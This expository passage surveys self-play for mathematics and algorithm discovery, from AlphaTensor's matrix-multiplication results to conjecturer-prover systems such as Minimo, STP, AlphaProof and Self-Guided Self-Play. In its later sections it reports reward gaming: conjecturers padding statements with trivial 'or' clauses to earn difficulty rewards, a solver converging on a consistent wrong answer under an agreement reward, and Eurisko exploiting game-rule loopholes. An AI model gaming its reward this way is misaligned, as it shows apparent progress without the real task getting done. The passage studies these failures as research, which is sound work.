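Each move represents one multiplication. The lists u and v determine which sums of entries to multiply, and w determines which answers use the product. Removing the 1s individually takes eight moves and gives the usual method. One of Strassen's seven moves represents (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which goes into c₁ and c₄. It removes two of the 1s but also changes six of the 0s to −1, so the block has 12 numbers to clear instead of eight. Strassen's other six moves clear all 12, but a program that looked only one move ahead would probably reject this move.

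The game has a perfect simulator, full information and a fixed set of moves, though there are usually more than 10^12 of them. A player could go on making useless moves forever, so the designers set a limit. The player loses one point per move, and on reaching the limit loses further points based on an estimate of how many more moves the block would need, so even a failed game produces an informative score.

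The game has no opponent to provide a curriculum. AlphaTensor, which is based on AlphaZero, partly made up for this by generating problems backwards. Finding the moves that clear a given block is very hard, but it is easy to choose random moves and build the block they would clear. Training on both these generated problems and the real ones worked much better than training on either alone. The random generator acted as a crude conjecturer whose problems were always solvable but never adjusted to the solver's level.

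AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49, although the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it multiplied a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80. Training one agent on all sizes up to 5 improved its overall performance, so some skill carried over between closely related problems.

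Other methods soon beat many of these results. The flip graph method, which Kauers and Moosbauer introduced in 2023, involves no self-play. It starts with a correct way to multiply matrices and makes small changes that keep it correct and may eventually save a multiplication. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) improved the records for about 30 matrix sizes, and *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) improved 207. For one special type of 3 by 3 matrix, *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta, 2025) reduced AlphaTensor's 15 multiplications to 14. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve also set records for several small sizes.

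The biggest advance concerned very large matrices. If a method multiplies n by n matrices with R multiplications, applying it repeatedly to N by N matrices takes a number of operations that grows like N^(log R / log n). The exponent is about 2.807 for Strassen's method and 2.778 for AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications. In October 2026, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out a result by OpenAI that lowers the exponent to 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI released a preprint in November arguing that the exponent can go no lower, and that a computer has checked only part of the proof. To get close to 2.25 by repetition, a 4 by 4 method would need to use only about 23 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 47. Turning the problem into a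 game with a small board made it suitable for self-play but left most of the possible improvement out of reach.

### Which features mattered

In the table, "convenient" means that a program succeeded without the feature, and "untested" means that every system here had the feature or a substitute that people supplied.

| Feature of Go | Experiment without it | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulator for the search | MuZero | Matched AlphaZero with a learned substitute | Convenient |
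| Cheap supply of real games | None | Every system trained on vast numbers of games | Untested |
| Full information | AlphaStar | Beat nearly all human players, with help from human games | Convenient |
| Small set of moves | DORA in two-player Diplomacy | Beat top players without human data | Convenient |
| Two players with opposed interests | DORA in seven-player Diplomacy; Hanabi agents | Played well with copies and badly with strangers | Necessary for playing with strangers |
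| An opponent | MuZero on Atari; AlphaTensor | Set records | Convenient |
| Games that always end | None | Designers set limits where the rules did not | Untested |
| An outcome that always settles the result | None | Every system received true results or scores | Untested |

Poker is better evidence than AlphaStar that full information is convenient but not necessary for self-play, because AlphaStar relied heavily on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that self-play without human data had succeeded in two-player poker, where players can't see each other's cards. It had also worked in six-player poker, so the trouble in Diplomacy probably comes from the need to cooperate, not the number of players.

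Mathematics differs from Go in the last two features in the table, which none of these experiments tested. A lost game of Go gives the program a definite result to learn from, but if the designers stop a search for a proof after an hour, the verifier has nothing to check.

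## Experiments: programs that invent and prove their own theorems

When a prover runs out of time, the statement may be false or the proof may have been too hard to find, so a failed attempt provides less information for training than a lost game of Go does.

Another difference from Go is that the conjecturer and prover have to cooperate, as Chen and Li point out. If the conjecturer earned a point whenever the prover failed, as a Go player does when its opponent loses, it could keep winning by proposing 1 + 1 = 3. If it earned a point whenever the prover succeeded, it could keep proposing 2 + 2 = 4. A useful conjecturer has to help the prover learn, so the designers have to decide how hard the problems should be, measure their difficulty, and reward the conjecturer for proposing problems at the right level.

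### One round of training

The usual measure of difficulty is the solve rate, s, which is the share of the prover's attempts at a problem that succeed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give the conjecturer a reward of 1 − s for each problem, except that it gets nothing if s is 0 or 1. Suppose a prover makes eight attempts at each of these conjectures:

| Conjecture | Valid proofs | Conjecturer's reward |
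|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 = 12 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| If n is even, n² is even | 6 of 8 | 0.25 |
| If n² is even, n is even | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The prover trains by expert iteration, so it imitates only the proofs that the verifier accepts. It learns nothing from the sum, which it already proves every time, or from the last two conjectures, for which it has no valid proof to imitate. Those two conjectures produce the same result, although Fermat's Last Theorem is true and the other statement is false (when n is 40, the formula gives 41 × 41).

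The third conjecture gives the prover two valid proofs to learn from. If training on them raises its success to four attempts in eight, the reward for proposing that statement falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The conjecturer then has to find something harder, which is how the loop produces a curriculum.

In Go, the learning signal is strongest when each side wins half the time. The solve-rate reward is instead highest for problems the prover hardly ever solves, because the verifier can pick out a rare success from many failures. But rare successes are hard to measure. A prover with a 2% chance of proving a statement will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, and even 32 attempts will all fail 52% of the time. The reward also does not depend on whether a statement is worth proving, and conjecturers learn to exploit this over long runs.

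### Starting from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) presents Minimo, the closest mathematical counterpart of AlphaZero. Minimo is a small language model that starts with random weights and the axioms of one subject, and trains without any human proofs or problems. The researchers tried it on propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, and group theory (the algebra of operations that can be undone, such as rotations).

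Minimo starts with a random network, which would normally write gibberish, so it limits each next symbol to those that could continue a well-formed statement. Most of its early equations in arithmetic are false, such as 2 + 1 = 0. The same network then guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks for a proof by choosing from a finite list of legal steps. In the first round, the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures.

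Minimo also learns from failed proof searches. A search that never proves 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. The program treats those steps as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3, removes any unnecessary ones, and adds the result to its training data. One search can yield hundreds of new true statements this way. When Poesia and colleagues switched this feature off, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy statements in all three subjects.

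Minimo measures difficulty by the probability that the prover's network assigns to the steps of the proof it found, rather than by a solve rate. If the network gives each of three steps a probability of 50%, the whole proof has a probability of 12.5%. The least probable 10% of proofs count as hard, the most probable 50% as trivial, and the rest as easy. The conjecturer learns to write statements that match these labels, so the program can prompt it for hard ones.

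Training lasted five rounds, with 200 conjectures in each. The proofs of these conjectures became longer in every subject:

| Subject | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from a 1952 logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial for Lean. Its success rate on both rose during training, although it never trained on them. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m, not n.

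These are elementary results, and the gains were already shrinking by the last rounds. Minimo never stores a theorem for later use, so every proof starts from the axioms. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them, so deeper theorems soon become too hard to prove. The conjecturer therefore mostly made its statements harder by making them longer. In group theory, where e stands for the operation that does nothing, an early conjecture was e = e. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). This theorem takes nine steps to prove but has little more content than e = e.

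### Starting from a language model

Dong and Ma (2025) wanted an algorithm that could "run and self-improve indefinitely without more data", but their Self-play Theorem Prover (*STP*) starts with a lot of data. The main version begins with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model that can already write Lean proofs. Dong and Ma train it further on proofs from Mathlib, then have it work mainly on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical problems.

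Expert iteration on a fixed collection like this soon runs short of new proofs. In one of Dong and Ma's experiments, a prover that had solved 11.4% of the statements made 2.5 million attempts at the rest, and only 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000. Training on so few proofs had almost no effect. By contrast, the prover solved at least 47% of the conjecturer's problems.

In each round, the conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, its proof, and one lemma used in the proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement not yet proved. It learns from valid proofs of problems it solved in less than half of its attempts. The conjecturer learns from conjectures that the prover solved between one and eight times out of 32, if the proof used the lemma.

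Two further rules are meant to keep the conjectures useful. One discards the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, because a long statement with a short proof is probably just complicated. The other gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements, because the conjecturer might otherwise settle on a single kind of problem. Statements written by people therefore steer the conjecturer throughout training.

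Some of its conjectures are sensible generalisations. From the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1, it conjectured that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Others are odd. From the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, it conjectured that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so this is weaker than the original theorem. Dong and Ma suggest that the conjecture may still help the prover connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

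Over 48 rounds, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%. Those two systems differed in other ways, but Dong and Ma also ran a fairer comparison in Isabelle, another proof checker. They continued training the same partly trained models with either STP or expert iteration, using the same number of attempted proofs. STP improved faster from each starting point.

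Even a perfect prover would score well below 100% on LeanWorkbook, because some of its statements are false or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements and found that only seven were provable. From this small sample they estimated that a perfect prover would solve between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection. By that estimate, STP had proved between 42% and 74% of the provable statements.

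STP also improved on problems outside its main training set. On miniF2F, a test of high-school competition mathematics, it solved 65.0% of the problems with 3,200 attempts per problem. A version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved 60.2% even with 102,400 attempts. This suggests that self-play helped the model find proofs that it would not have found just by making more attempts. But STP solved only eight of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a difficult undergraduate competition.

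In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues added a third role that judges the quality of the conjectures. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more of its training problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

### Problems written by people

DeepMind's AlphaProof resembles AlphaZero more in how it searches than in where it gets its problems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that copying AlphaZero directly would not work because mathematics has no equivalent of the empty board that starts every game of Go, from which a program can reach all the positions it needs by playing. A prover instead needs a large and varied supply of statements.

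DeepMind started with about a million problems written by people. A language model translated them from ordinary language into Lean, producing multiple versions of each, for a total of about 80 million statements. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days, compared with about 80,000 for the prover's main training. The main training was not self-play, because the system did not set its own problems.

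The prover had also learned from people's work before that training began. Its 3-billion-parameter network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.

AlphaProof's search builds a proof one step at a time, and Lean works out what remains to be proved after each step. The search has no opponent, but some steps split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. The program judges the position by its hardest part, because proving the others is useless if that one fails. If one part needs three more steps and another needs seven, the position counts as seven steps from a proof.

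For each training problem, the program chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove the statement, so it can still learn from a statement that a translation error has made false. If the search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the attempt adds nothing to the training data. The program prioritizes new problems and those it has solved on some recent attempts but not others. It returns less often to problems it always or never solves. This applies the principle behind the solve-rate reward to selecting existing problems rather than inventing new ones.

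AlphaProof comes closer to self-play on problems that ordinary search can't solve. For each one, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. It works from 791 examples of how to vary a problem, and its more promising variants become the starting point for others. A copy of the prover then trains on the variants and the original problem together. The language model acts as the conjecturer, but it doesn't learn from the prover's results.

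Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry, and on 189 Putnam problems:

| Average computing power per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
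| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants helped, but it took a lot of computing power. Increasing the budget 1,000-fold, from 12 chip-hours to 500 chip-days, raised the scores by about 15 to 17 percentage points. The gains were also uneven. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

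Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together the programs scored 28 out of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than the contestants had.

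Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For each problem that required an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested 500 possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

### Learning from a growing library

A prover can also improve without any change to its network. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's language model o3, without retraining, both to write conjectures and to prove them. Its Conjecturing-Proving Loop adds each newly proved theorem and its proof to a library, which the model reads before it writes the next conjecture or proof.

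The researchers chose three little-known ideas from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, and renamed them P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 could not easily rely on memory. P2 stands for "α-open", which describes a set that lies within the interior of the closure of its own interior. Taking the interior removes a set's edge points, and taking the closure adds them. For example, the number line with the points 1, ½, ⅓ and so on removed is α-open. The target, which the researchers did not give o3 in advance, was Olav Njåstad's 1965 theorem that the overlap of any two α-open sets is also α-open.

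The loop found and proved the theorem in five of 20 runs. A simpler program, which wrote each statement and its proof together, never found it in 20 runs with the same budget, although it proved an average of 328 theorems per run, compared with 106 for the loop.

A simple calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose a model proposes a theorem with probability q and proves it with probability r at each attempt. The chance of adding the theorem to the library is q × r if the model makes one attempt, and

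q × (1 − (1 − r)^N)

if it makes up to N attempts. Suppose the model is equally likely to propose an easy theorem, with r at 50%, and a hard one, with r at 5%. With one attempt each, it will prove the easy theorem ten times as often as the hard one. With up to 16 attempts, the limit in the experiment, it will prove the easy one only about 1.8 times as often. Separating the two roles therefore costs more attempts per theorem but finds more of the hard ones.

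The library also helped. When Kasaura and colleagues ran the prover on the target theorem again, it succeeded in seven of 80 runs when given one of the libraries from before the discovery, and in none of 80 without a library. The published example proof uses none of the other generated theorems as lemmas, so the model seems to have learned a method of argument from those theorems.

People still chose the three definitions, and the target was a natural conjecture given those definitions. The researchers also kept using o3 after stronger models appeared, because they had designed the test around what o3 could not already do.

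### Tasks that come with an answer

Absolute Zero uses programming instead of theorem proving, which avoids some of the trouble with failed proofs. A language model invents a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. This gives a correct answer before the same model tries to solve the problem.

Suppose the program sorts a list and removes the first number, so that the input [3, 1, 2] gives [2, 3]. The system can use this to create a task of finding the output, finding an input that produces [2, 3], or writing a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. The computer can check any of these answers by comparing values or running code. AlphaTensor's random generator also produced problems with known solutions, but here the same model sets and solves the problems, and it receives the solve-rate reward for those it sets.

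The model trained on none of the usual collections of problems and answers, yet it scored 1.8 points higher on average in mathematics and programming than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Zhao and colleagues also found that skill carried over from programming to mathematics. After two models with 7 billion parameters trained only on programming tasks they had invented, their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, compared with an average gain of 0.65 points for models trained on programming problems from people.

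This is better evidence that skill can spread from one task to another than anything in the AlphaZero experiments, where each game needed its own network. However, these language models had already learned a lot of mathematics from human text, and practice with programs may have taught them to use that knowledge more carefully, for instance by working in steps. Larger starting models also gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

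### How much human mathematics went in

The table compares what people supplied to each system with what AlphaZero received.

| System | Network at the start | Source of the problems | Other human material |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | The starting position of each game | The rules |
| Minimo | Random weights | Its own conjectures | Axioms and a list of legal proof steps |
| STP | Language model trained on Lean proofs | Its own conjectures and about 89,000 human statements | Proofs from Mathlib |
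| AlphaProof | Network trained on about 300 billion tokens | About a million human problems, with variants for hard targets | Proof steps from Mathlib |
| Conjecturing-Proving Loop | The language model o3 | Its own conjectures | Mathlib and three definitions |
| Absolute Zero | Language model | Its own programming tasks | The Python language |

Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero because it needs no human supervision, but this is true only of the self-play stage, which adds no human data. All the mathematical systems except Minimo are more like AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games before it improved by self-play. Their results show that self-play can add to what a model has learned from people, but not that a program can reach the same level without that help, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

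Minimo does start from almost nothing, and it proved by far the simplest theorems. But it attempted only 1,000 conjectures, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. It also had no way to build on earlier theorems. Its weak results could be due to the lack of human mathematics, the short training or the inability to reuse theorems, and we can't separate these explanations with this experiment.

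Human proofs show a model how to argue, while human statements and definitions show it which results people care about. A program might learn to argue by itself, as AlphaZero learned to play without human games. But the axioms don't contain information about which results people care about, so even a much larger Minimo would need some other criterion for ranking a deep theorem above e = e.

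## Experiments: why mathematical self-play stops improving

Most experiments with conjecturers and provers have been short. They show that self-play can improve a prover, but not how long it keeps improving. In longer runs, improvement has slowed or stopped. Some of the causes are faults in the training method that a better method avoids. Another is that mathematical self-play has no built-in way to tell which problems are worth posing. This already caused trouble in the 1970s.

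### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his 1976 thesis at Stanford University. It invented mathematical concepts and conjectures but could not prove anything, and it had no neural network. AM began with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb (Lenat 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). The heuristics proposed tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and gave reasons for each one. AM rated each task by these reasons and always did the highest-rated one first.

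AM had a heuristic for generalising any concept with very few examples. When it compared objects at random it hardly ever found two equal sets, so it tried looser versions of equality. One of these was "has the same length as", which led to the natural numbers. AM then defined multiplication and divisors, and used a heuristic about extreme cases to pick out numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. Those with exactly three, such as 49, were all squares, and their square roots all seemed to be prime. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. About half of AM's 300 or so new concepts were already known to mathematicians.

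AM made fewer discoveries the longer it ran. As its new concepts drifted away from the ones it had started with, the same 250 heuristics became less useful. AM never mastered remainders or powers, and it stopped making progress in number theory. Lenat concluded that the program needed to invent new heuristics as well as new concepts.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same form as mathematical concepts, so heuristics could modify one another. This was an attempt at recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, because the rules for making discoveries were supposed to improve too. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that improving heuristics was much harder than he had expected. The small edits that had turned good mathematical concepts into other good concepts nearly always turned good heuristics into useless ones.

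Lenat traced the difference to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are identical by comparing their items pair by pair until both lists run out. If a small edit deletes the comparison of items, the program tests only whether the lists are the same length, so the edit has turned equality of lists into equality of numbers. Small edits don't work this way on heuristics. Deleting the condition from "if a concept has very few examples, generalise it" leaves "generalise it", which is bad advice for most concepts.

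AM's success therefore owed a lot to a language that happened to suit mathematics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded more generally that discovery programs depend crucially on how they represent concepts.

Lenat designed a new language for Eurisko in which a small edit to a heuristic usually produced something meaningful. In about 500 hours on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts, 200 of which were interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was powerful in set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because people had already explored those subjects thoroughly. Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled it, but this always caused bugs.

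Eurisko did better at a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, mostly by exploiting loopholes. Under one rule, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. A simulated battle showed which of two designs was better, whereas mathematics offered no such test for comparing two concepts. Even so, Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win, because he had gone through the heuristics after about every 12 hours of computing and removed the bad ones.

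Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called the program a methodological failure despite its results, because nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to explain them. Lenat's account of Lisp is plausible, but it came after the fact.

### A conjecturer with a Guide

Researchers can remove one part of a modern system at a time and rerun it. Bailey and colleagues did this in 2026 with Self-Guided Self-Play, the method with a third role that judges the conjectures. They wanted to know how many problems from a fixed set of hard ones it could solve in a much longer run than earlier experiments had tried. They started with problems that software had translated into Lean. Removing those that existing provers solved easily, that a prover could disprove, or that a language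 model judged unprovable left 3,323 problems.

Separate copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model that can already write Lean proofs, act as the prover, the conjecturer and the Guide. In each round, the prover attempts every problem eight times. For each problem the prover has never solved, the conjecturer writes a related but easier statement, which the prover also attempts eight times. The prover then trains on its valid proofs, except those for problems it solved in more than half of its attempts.

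The conjecturer's reward for a statement is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is the solve-rate reward that Absolute Zero uses, 1 − s, except that it also drops to 0 if s is among the highest 30% in that round. The Guide supplies the other factor:

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the unsolved problem ranges from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0.

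Suppose the prover solves a short, relevant lemma in two attempts out of eight, and the Guide gives it a relevance of 4 with no complexity or redundancy. The lemma's reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Another statement strings together loosely related clauses, and the prover solves it once in eight attempts. Its R_solve is higher, at 0.875, but a complexity of 4 reduces its reward to zero. If R_solve were the only reward, the conjecturer would learn to write more statements like the second one.

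Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's marking scheme themselves rather than through self-play. They ran the system for a long time, identified what was wrong with its conjectures, and changed the Guide's instructions to mark down conjectures with those flaws. They then left the Guide unchanged throughout training.

### What the long run achieved

The baseline was the best of three forms of ordinary reinforcement learning, trained on the same 3,323 problems without any invented ones. It failed to solve 1,346 of them, or about 40%, in four million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of those remaining problems within eight million attempts, progressing steadily from the start. Reinforcement learning had therefore levelled off while some of the remaining problems could still be solved.

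The small model needed 6.3 million attempts, including those at invented problems, to overtake the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. By then it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem in the collection, compared with the larger model's four, and had trained on the collection as it went. A problem counted as solved if any of its attempts succeeded. The result shows how much long training on particular problems can achieve, but not that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

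To estimate where the runs were heading, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the number of attempts so far, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the rise is halfway complete, and B sets how steep the rise is. The fitted A was 67.1%, 7% higher than for reinforcement learning.

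This curve has a limit because Bailey and colleagues chose a formula that must flatten, since a solve rate can't pass 100%. The data determine only the height at which it flattens, and only roughly. Late in a run, a curve that is approaching 67% can be hard to tell from one that still gains a little with every doubling of attempts. When the researchers left out the last 30% of the data, the estimated limit was 1.6% lower, so the estimate rose as the run went on.

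If the estimate is right, this system would leave about 1,090 of the 3,323 problems unsolved however long it ran. Some of them may have no proof, because the filter kept any problem on which the language model's judgment was uncertain. The number of provable problems is therefore unknown, and a different method might solve many of the unsolved ones.

### Taking the system apart

Four further runs each changed a part of the system.

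| Version | Problems solved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Fitted limit of 67.1% | Conjectures stayed about as long and simple as the original problems |
| No Guide | Fitted limit of 65.5% | Over 80% of conjectures became "or" statements |
| Conjecturer not trained | Fewer than without the Guide, but more than reinforcement learning | The prover soon learned everything the conjecturer could offer |
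| Conjecturer not shown unsolved problems, and no Guide | No more than reinforcement learning | Conjectures were hard but useless |
| Prover trained by a different rule | No more than that rule achieves without self-play | The conjecturer stopped receiving rewards |

Without the Guide, the conjecturer learned to write moderately difficult problems with almost no mathematics in them. By the end, nearly all of its statements joined several clauses with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Such a statement is true if any one clause is true. Given "x² = 7 or x³ > 1,000 or x² + 1 > 0", where x is any real number, a prover only has to prove the last clause. If it sometimes works on the wrong one, its solve rate falls between 0 and 1, and the conjecturer earns a reward. This version gave the prover far more solvable problems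 to train on than the full system did, but the prover learned less from them.

The Guide clearly kept the quality of the conjectures higher, but its effect on the final score is less certain. When Bailey and colleagues repeated the fit for the full system on random halves of the data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If the fit for the version without the Guide is equally uncertain, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.6 points, which is as large as the gap between 67.1% and 65.5%. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout the run, which is better evidence that the Guide helped.

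Showing the conjecturer the unsolved problems had a much larger effect. When it was asked only for interesting theorems and rewarded only for difficulty, it produced many hard statements, but they gave the prover no net gain in problems solved. In Go, a supply of well-matched problems was enough because every game is practice at Go itself, but in mathematics the problems also have to help the prover with the unsolved ones.

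There is some evidence that the conjectures in the full system helped the prover solve problems. For the last 300 problems it solved, the prover could train on more and more of the related conjectures as it got closer to a solution. We would expect this pattern if the conjectures were stepping stones to the solutions, but a prover that was simply getting stronger would produce a similar one.

An untrained conjecturer, like the one in AlphaProof, can't become degenerate, but its range is fixed. As the prover mastered that range, the number of useful conjectures fell, and the system turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

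### When the prover stops varying

The last row of the table shows a failure that starts with the prover. Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are, and reinforcement learning tends to reduce it because the model repeats whatever has worked. In the version that used a different training rule, CISPO, entropy fell so quickly that the prover ended up making nearly the same attempt every time.

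The conjecturer learns less when the prover nearly always tries the same approach. Suppose a problem has two plausible approaches and only one works. If the prover picks each half the time, eight attempts will all use the same approach less than 1% of the time. If it picks one of them 99% of the time, they will all use the same approach about 92% of the time. When that happens, the solve rate is either 0 or 1. The conjecturer gets no reward for either, so it can't learn which problems are at the right level.

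Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training only on valid proofs of problems that were hard for the prover. The prover's entropy then stayed stable, apparently because it kept receiving new conjectures. Bailey and colleagues also expect that other remedies, such as a bonus for varied outputs, would make CISPO usable.

A reliable verifier does not prevent this sort of breakdown. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study by Lin in which models were trained to write code and real tests checked their answers. The models improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero.

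### Bad problems and bad rewards

A conjecturer can also damage training by writing problems that have no definite answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse* with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output, much as in Absolute Zero. They varied two factors separately.

A gate decided which problems the model could train on. When the gate was on, a program had to run without errors and give the same output twice. The solver's reward was either a point for the correct output or an agreement reward, equal to the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. Under the agreement reward, if 12 attempts give 7 and four give 8, each 7 earns 0.75 and each 8 earns 0.25, even if the right answer is 8.

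Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
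| Off | Correct answers | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the gate on, the model improved even when it received no feedback on whether its answers were correct. In Python, no reward prevented failure once the gate was off. The solver with the agreement reward ended up giving the same wrong answer every time, which earned the maximum reward. The solver with the true reward failed because its training set filled up with programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stored a set, and was therefore impossible to learn to predict. The tiny language has no such programs, which is why the solver with the true reward did not fail there without a gate.

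The table indicates that a strict gate alone was enough to prevent collapse, at least for this model in runs of up to 700 steps. Chen and colleagues summarise the study more broadly, as showing that self-play collapses if either the gate or the reward fails.

Letting invalid programs through the gate did damage that some test scores did not reflect. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of them, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy barely changed. At 20%, it still scored 65% on the test. At 40%, it scored 0.4%, but its average over a broader set of tests stayed close to its starting level and did not reflect the collapse. Loosening the gate after 150 steps of strict training eventually did harm too.

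Lean provides much of this protection automatically. It rejects badly formed statements and always gives the same result for the same proof. A prover that learns only from proofs that Lean accepts shouldn't fail in either of these ways, though Pu and colleagues did not test one. But a gate only establishes that a problem has a definite answer, and every one of the long "or" statements could have passed it.

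The strict gate did not keep improvement going either. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by revisiting old problems until about step 440, and then stopped. By the late stages, fewer than 1% of its proposals qualified for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty requirement, not the gate. The model could still write valid programs but had run out of new ones of the right difficulty.

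### New abilities or sharper old ones?

A model whose scores keep rising may only be getting more reliable at things it could already do. The dispute over this possibility began with ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models beat their starting models when each had a few attempts per problem, but the starting models solved more problems when each had very many attempts.

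Suppose a starting model solves problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 60% and lowers its rate on B to zero. The trained model does far better with one attempt at each problem. But with 500 attempts at each, the starting model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

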